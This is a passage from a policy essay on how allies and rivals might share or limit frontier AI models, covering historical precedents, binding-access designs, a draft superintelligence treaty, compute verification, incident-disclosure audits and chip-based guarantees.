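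The arrangements that lasted are most alike in that a party that stopped sharing would have harmed itself as well as its partners. INTELSAT's members gave up joint ownership after leaving had become less harmful to them. Pre-release testing of AI models is less protected in this way. If a developer shuts AISI out, it loses some free expert advice, but its products keep working and most of its customers never notice.

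### Were these the easy cases?

We know about these arrangements because they lasted, so we cannot use them to estimate how often sharing succeeds. They may also have been easy cases, since each left out something that would have been much harder to share. The United States broadcast one GPS signal openly and encrypted another. The open signal is now accurate, but *GPS Accuracy* notes that the military version is still more secure and harder to jam. INTELSAT did not share rockets, and the launch notices do not describe the missiles.

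GPS was especially easy to share because it is a broadcast, so an extra user costs the United States nothing and does not weaken the signal for anyone else. Users also learn nothing about how to build the satellites. An advanced AI model is harder to share because each extra user takes up expensive computing power, might use the model to attack computer networks, and can attempt distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

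A fairer test would take every arrangement that governments began in a given period and count how many survived. Nobody seems to have done this for technology sharing, but a few failures show that modest content is not enough to make an arrangement last. From 1994 American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on subjects such as protecting nuclear material from theft. The American government approved the topics in advance and decided which parts of its laboratories the visitors could enter. In 1998 the two sides demonstrated a model storage system in Beijing, and both were reportedly pleased with it. The exchange ended the next year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Critics have since discredited many of the committee's claims. The programme had cost little and involved few people, so hardly anyone in Washington lost much when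 it ended.

NATO and Russia had a system for sharing air-traffic data, meant to help them deal with hijacked aircraft. It covered civilian flights more than military secrets. They declared it ready in 2011, but NATO abandoned it in 2014 when Russia annexed Crimea. Both sides could still watch their own airspace without it.

The Anglo-American Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 is the clearest exception to the pattern, because it covers nuclear weapon design and has outlasted nearly everything in the table. Few countries that now want access to advanced AI models have as much to offer in return as Britain did.

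## Proposals to make sharing binding and verifiable

GPS and the missile launch notices lasted partly because stopping them would have hurt the country that stopped. AI sharing has little of this protection, so researchers have proposed adding it by penalizing withdrawal or removing the promiser's control over delivery. Other proposals deal with verification, since a penalty for breaking a promise works only if someone notices the breach.

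### Making it harder to stop

The table compares five designs. Each reduces the promiser's power to stop delivery, but in every case someone still has significant power to stop it.

| Design | Who can still stop delivery | What a hostile legislature could do | What an export-control office could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty matched by domestic law | Either government, and the developer if the law only permits sharing | Repeal the law or pass a later one that overrides it | Refuse a licence, unless the law removes the need for one |
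| Guaranteed-access contract | The developer, at a price, or its home government | Void the contract or cancel the compensation | Forbid the developer to perform it |
| Joint ownership | The country where the computers stand | Stop paying its share or exclude foreign owners | Block transfers of weights and chips to the other owners |
| Chip supply tied to membership | The few countries that make advanced chips | Ban exports even to members in good standing | Delay or refuse individual shipments |
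| Weights held by a third party | The custodian or its host government | Ban future deposits | Refuse the deposit, or penalise a custodian that releases the weights |

A treaty on sharing would be stronger if each country also passed a law binding its own officials and companies. An American law could exempt named allied testers from export licences and require developers to let them test models before release. The AUKUS exemption covers only the licences. With both provisions, officials could not block a test by delaying a licence or asking the developer to wait. Congress could still override both with a later statute.

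A more modest law would let the export-control office keep its powers but make them harder to use. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants any attempt to restrict an AI model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These rules would have forced the government to explain the directive it sent Anthropic in June 2026, but might not have ended it sooner. The directive lasted 18 days, and most lawsuits take longer unless a judge grants an emergency order. A foreign tester would also have to rely on the developer to sue, unless the law let the tester sue too.

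Under a guaranteed-access contract, the customer would pay in advance for a fixed amount of use, and the developer would owe compensation if the service stopped. The contract could require the developer to pay even if a government ordered the cut-off. The developer would then have a reason to lobby against such an order, but it would charge more for taking the risk. Compensation would help a hospital that had to change suppliers, but would do little for AISI, which needs access to the model itself.

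Joint ownership modelled on INTELSAT would give allies votes as well as a claim to compensation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores a partnership in which the United States, allied democracies and the leading companies would train advanced models together. The main attraction is sharing the cost. Belfield expected a leading training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade if trends continued, and the computers about ten times as much. The partnership would resemble the F-35 fighter programme, which put partner countries in three tiers and gave those that paid more a larger share of the technology and earlier deliveries.

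But the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, although Turkey was a partner and made parts for the aircraft. An owner's votes give it little protection if the computers are in another country and that country's government orders the operator to lock the owner out. The partners could keep computers and copies of the weights in several countries, but every copy would be another target for thieves. Belfield rates such a partnership as safer and more legitimate than a private or national project, but less feasible than either.

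Belfield also suggests using chips to reward countries that follow common rules. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards, check compliance and help countries share in the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country could not easily stockpile chips and then break the rules, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. Many steps in making advanced chips also depend on just one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods that Belfield considers has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

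This threat works well against countries that buy chips, but it would do little to hold the United States to a promise to share its models. The Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold their parts of the supply chain, but they would be threatening a major customer and, in Taiwan's case, its main source of arms. Belfield acknowledges that excluded countries would have more reason to smuggle chips or develop their own, and that they might resent the division into two classes, as some resent the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for allowing only certain countries to have nuclear weapons.

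Access to American chips can change quickly, even for allies. The Biden administration's rules assumed that close allies should be exempt from most restrictions, but the Trump administration rescinded them. In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft replacement in *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, carried by The Indian Express. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments, and larger installations could require visits from American export officials. For 200,000 chips or more, the United States was considering demanding investment in American data centres or security guarantees. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, said the breadth of the draft raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. An ally's chip supply would be safer under an agreement that members could change only together than under a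 regulation that one department can rewrite.

The fifth design is based on a practice in the software industry, where suppliers sometimes deposit their code with a custodian so that customers can keep using a product if the supplier fails. An AI developer could deposit encrypted weights in a neutral country and split the key among five governments, so that any three together could unlock the weights. If the developer's home government cut off access in breach of the agreement, the others could run the deposited model.

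The deposit would protect users even if the promiser later changed its mind, but the export-control office would first have to allow the deposit. American controls also still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, so a custodian that did business in the United States would take a risk by releasing the weights. Even if the custodian released them, the receivers would need enough chips to run the model and would have no right to its successor.

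### What allies have asked for since June 2026

Proposals for allied access after the June directive have mostly been less ambitious than these designs. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why* argues that Australia cannot afford to build a frontier model and should first try to influence how the United States shares its models with allies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers should act together because none can match American or Chinese AI alone. A group of allies would be harder to cut off than one ally, because Washington would lose more customers and goodwill. But the group could deter a cut-off only if every member were willing to accept losses for the sake of whichever one Washington excluded.

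Allies have not always used their bargaining power. Axios reports that in late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, while the White House was still restricting their access to models. Europe's strongest bargaining power is in supply chains, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The EU also sent a delegation to Washington to arrange a regular dialogue on technology, including frontier models, but a dialogue guarantees nothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected NATO leaders to discuss the dispute over access only informally when they met in Ankara in July.

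A useful guarantee would have to say who regains access first after a suspension, because a promise to "restore access" could be met by restoring it to selected users or to the public. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Mythos 5 came back only for approved American government organisations and participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected users, while Fable 5 returned to the public.

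Chinese models are a less reliable alternative than they seemed. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. Countries can keep using the Chinese weights they have already downloaded, but they may not get the weights of future models.

Most poorer countries are asking for benefit sharing, which means giving countries that do not build advanced AI some of its gains, through cheap access, computing power, training or money. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, favours a system centred on the United Nations. It lists a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, a UN report on voluntary ways to pay for this, and China's proposal for a World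 AI Cooperation Organization. Donors can stop paying if funding is voluntary. Belfield's agency would make benefit sharing harder to drop by putting it in the same institution as the inspections that richer members want.

The United States is mainly offering to sell its AI. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an American AI Export Program with loans for foreign buyers, help with using AI in public services, and a scheme to combine leading companies from partner countries with American technology. These measures would make American AI easier to adopt but do not guarantee that it will stay available, so buyers could become more vulnerable to losing access.

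### From voluntary disclosure to verified limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has proposed a much more demanding plan. MIRI thinks superintelligence, or AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. The treaty is meant to limit AI, but neither country could trust the limits without learning a great deal about the other's chips and research.

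The two countries would reach the treaty in stages, which Scher and colleagues offer as one possible path and not as a recommendation.

| Stage | What the two countries would disclose | What they would commit to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited information about chips and research | A joint declaration, including no first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| 2 | Yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs | Voluntary safety commitments |
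| 3 | Enough about chip use to test methods of checking it | Negotiations on binding limits |
| 4 | Everything the treaty's technical body learns | Verified limits on training, research and chips |

In two further stages, the world would use the delay to solve the safety problems and then build superintelligence safely.

The second-stage reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, as well as the location and capacity of data centres. They would leave out weights and algorithms, so neither side would hand over the means to copy a model. If either side left at this point, the other would have lost little. Data centre locations are somewhat sensitive because they could help an attacker, but satellites can already find the largest ones.

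In the fourth stage, the draft forbids any new training run that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

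The draft also contains an unusually strong sharing pledge. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, without filtering any of it. The pledge does not extend to models, so a country would get access to a model trained elsewhere only if the owner agreed.

A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval. But the council would decide by consensus and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Both would probably refuse to sign without that veto. Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on each country's own intelligence agencies and on protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

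### How easy should it be to leave?

The MIRI draft has no end date. A country could withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that time. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against it.

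A government that had decided to race would seem to have little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues concede that preventing withdrawal is difficult in practice, noting that North Korea left the NPT and accepted sanctions to keep its nuclear programme. They mention some stronger barriers. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or countries could place important computers in a third country that could confiscate them.

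The proposal in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) would make leaving much easier. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member facing extraordinary circumstances could leave with four months' notice.

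The notice period is meant to let members respond in time if a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

An easy exit makes a government more willing to join, especially when its view of AI may change within a year. It may also reduce cheating, because a government that cannot leave lawfully may break the rules in secret instead of giving its partners notice. An easy exit can also make it easier to return. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again after Trump returned to office.

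The Paris example is also an argument against an easy exit, because each new president could reverse the last one's decision. In the repeated game, an easy exit raises h, the yearly chance that a successor ends the arrangement. It may also attract governments that want to learn what they can and then leave. Exit clauses don't prevent informal exits. Russia could have left New START with three months' notice, but it suspended its participation and stayed a member.

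An easy exit seems reasonable for an agreement that only involves sharing, because a country that leaves loses access to later information and doesn't gain the freedom to race, as it would by leaving an agreement on limits. The main danger is that a departing country will misuse information it has already received. Members could therefore allow a fairly quick exit but keep former members bound by the rules on secrecy and use, although these rules would still be hard to enforce against a rival.

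### What inspectors can establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a country could check the AI programme of another that was willing to cheat. Scher and Thiergart both worked at MIRI, and Scher helped write the draft treaty, so the treaty is not independent evidence that their methods would work.

Physical inspections could begin almost immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Sales records from chipmakers could show whether a country had declared all its chips. Power supplies could also help reveal undeclared chips, since an H100 uses about 700 watts, as much as an average American home, and large clusters need big transmission lines. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use a similar amount of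 electricity, to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre.

To let inspectors check what the chips are doing, the owner would keep a record of every job, and the inspectors would re-run some of the jobs on a computer that both sides trusted. They could then work out whether enough time was missing from the record to hide a forbidden training run.

A data centre that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, nearly a tenth of the total. If inspectors confirmed how the owner used 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 would be only about half of what the run needs, so they could rule out such a run at that site in that month. But a cheat could spread the run over several months or data centres, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained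 chip-hours across all sites and months.

Some methods require no access to a company's code. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still run a model to answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

Shared test results also need checking, because a developer could let a foreign institute test one model and then release another. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved, could confirm that the tested and released models have the same weights without revealing those weights. Scher and Thiergart doubted that the chips of 2024 could withstand an attack by a powerful state. They also thought that most verification methods needed years of research before anyone could use them.

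Monitoring everyday use is harder than checking a test, because inspectors need to know about every running copy of a model, and even a single stolen copy could run without being monitored. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely.

### Why a complete disclosure is hard to prove

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and release advanced AI. A promise to disclose every serious incident is harder to audit than a constraint, because the auditor has to establish that no incident was left out rather than look for something definite.

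Inspectors can measure the chips, electricity and time that a large training run uses. An incident, like the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, may involve one agent for a few minutes and use almost no computing power. Inspectors know roughly how many chip-hours a data centre should have, but no one has a similar baseline for a company's incidents.

Random checks can help if the company keeps honest records. Suppose a company's internal log contains 100 incidents and it has reported only 95 of them to a partner government. Inspectors choose 20 entries at random and compare them with the reports. They miss the concealment only if all five unreported incidents are among the 80 entries they did not check. The chance of finding at least one is:

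1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

Checking 40 entries raises the chance to about 93%. A company facing those odds every few months would take a serious risk by hiding incidents it had logged.

But if the company had never logged the five incidents, the log would contain 95 entries, all of them reported. Inspectors could check every one and find nothing wrong. The company might have left the incidents out on purpose, or its staff might not have noticed them. A strict reporting rule could make this worse by giving staff a reason to call an incident a glitch.

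A company might also delete log entries when it heard that inspectors were coming. To prevent this, it could send the inspectors a daily digital fingerprint of the log, a short code calculated from the log's contents. The fingerprint would not reveal any entries, but it would no longer match the log if the company later changed or removed one.

To find unlogged incidents, inspectors would have to look at the underlying activity. If the five incidents were hidden among a million agent runs, checking 20,000 runs at random would give only about a 10% chance of including one of them. To reach 68% again, inspectors would have to check about 200,000 runs and recognise an incident when they saw one. Software could do much of this checking, but it might miss the same incidents that the company's own software missed.

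Employees may be a better source. The MIRI draft would cancel any contract that stopped them from reporting a violation, and would offer whistleblowers asylum abroad. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a single embarrassing incident, because more people are likely to know about the project. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 45% for a project known to 30 people and about 6% for an incident known to three.

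### Guarantees built into chips

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would build some of the checking into the hardware. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip inside a case designed to detect tampering. The processor could record what the chip did, control which other chips it connected to, or block a forbidden job. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how rival countries might use such devices.

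Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Agreeing on a design that both the United States and China trusted could take longer. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security designs to be too weak, because chipmakers rush to sell their products and usually face less serious attackers. A government might also suspect that the other side had hidden a weakness in the design.

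The two countries could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could supply its own security processor for every chip, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. The countries would also have to oversee the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling works better for devices than for incidents because inspectors can count the devices as they leave the factory.

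Older chips without the device would still need monitoring, and a government could claim to have lost some newer chips that it had moved to a secret site. If every chip needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working, the missing ones would eventually stop.

Hardware could also protect access. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might permanently allow approved jobs, such as running a model the parties had confirmed to be safe. An ally that held such chips and a copy of the model could keep using it whatever a later American government decided. But this feature would be very difficult to build into early versions, and the ally would still depend on the United States for the next model.

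A flexHEG could show that a company had run a particular job, but not that the company had reported everything it learned from the results. It would therefore help verify promises about models and tests more than promises to warn of incidents.

### What the first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using these devices. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they are doing, and countries respond to violations themselves. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules directly, and nobody can change them unless several countries approve.

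The second type seems more durable because a new government could not simply decide to ignore it. But if one country secretly finds a way round the rules, its chips are unrestricted while its rival's are still restricted. The rival may need time to remove the restrictions, and the cheating country's lead grows in the meantime. Under a verification-based agreement, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the violation, so the first country to cheat gains less.

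Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the temptation to defect. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth W, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If r is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first defector wins a race that does not, neither side gains by defecting as long as:

W × (1 − r) × p < 1

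If W is 1.5 and r is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as p is below about 74%. Suppose quick detection keeps p at 55% under a verification-based agreement, while a secret way round the rules raises it to 80% under a ruleset-based one. Defecting is then worth about 0.74 under the first agreement and 1.08 under the second, so only the first is stable.

The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If W is 2, the highest tolerable p falls from 74% to about 56%, which leaves little room for slow detection. In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would prefer losing to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this simplification can make defection look less tempting than it is. If losing is worth 0.3 in the original example, the highest tolerable p falls to about 68%.

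Agreements that rely on verification leave all the chips able to do forbidden work, so if the agreement collapses, both sides can start racing immediately. If a violation lasting only a few hours could give one country a decisive advantage, detection would come too late, and rules built into the chips would be safer. Aarne and Petrie did not think such a quick advantage was plausible in April 2025.

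The argument about speed also applies to sharing pledges. A customer notices at once when a developer withdraws a model, so better verification would add little. The customer mainly needs a way to penalize withdrawal. Quick detection would matter much more for incident warnings, which can stop without the partner noticing.
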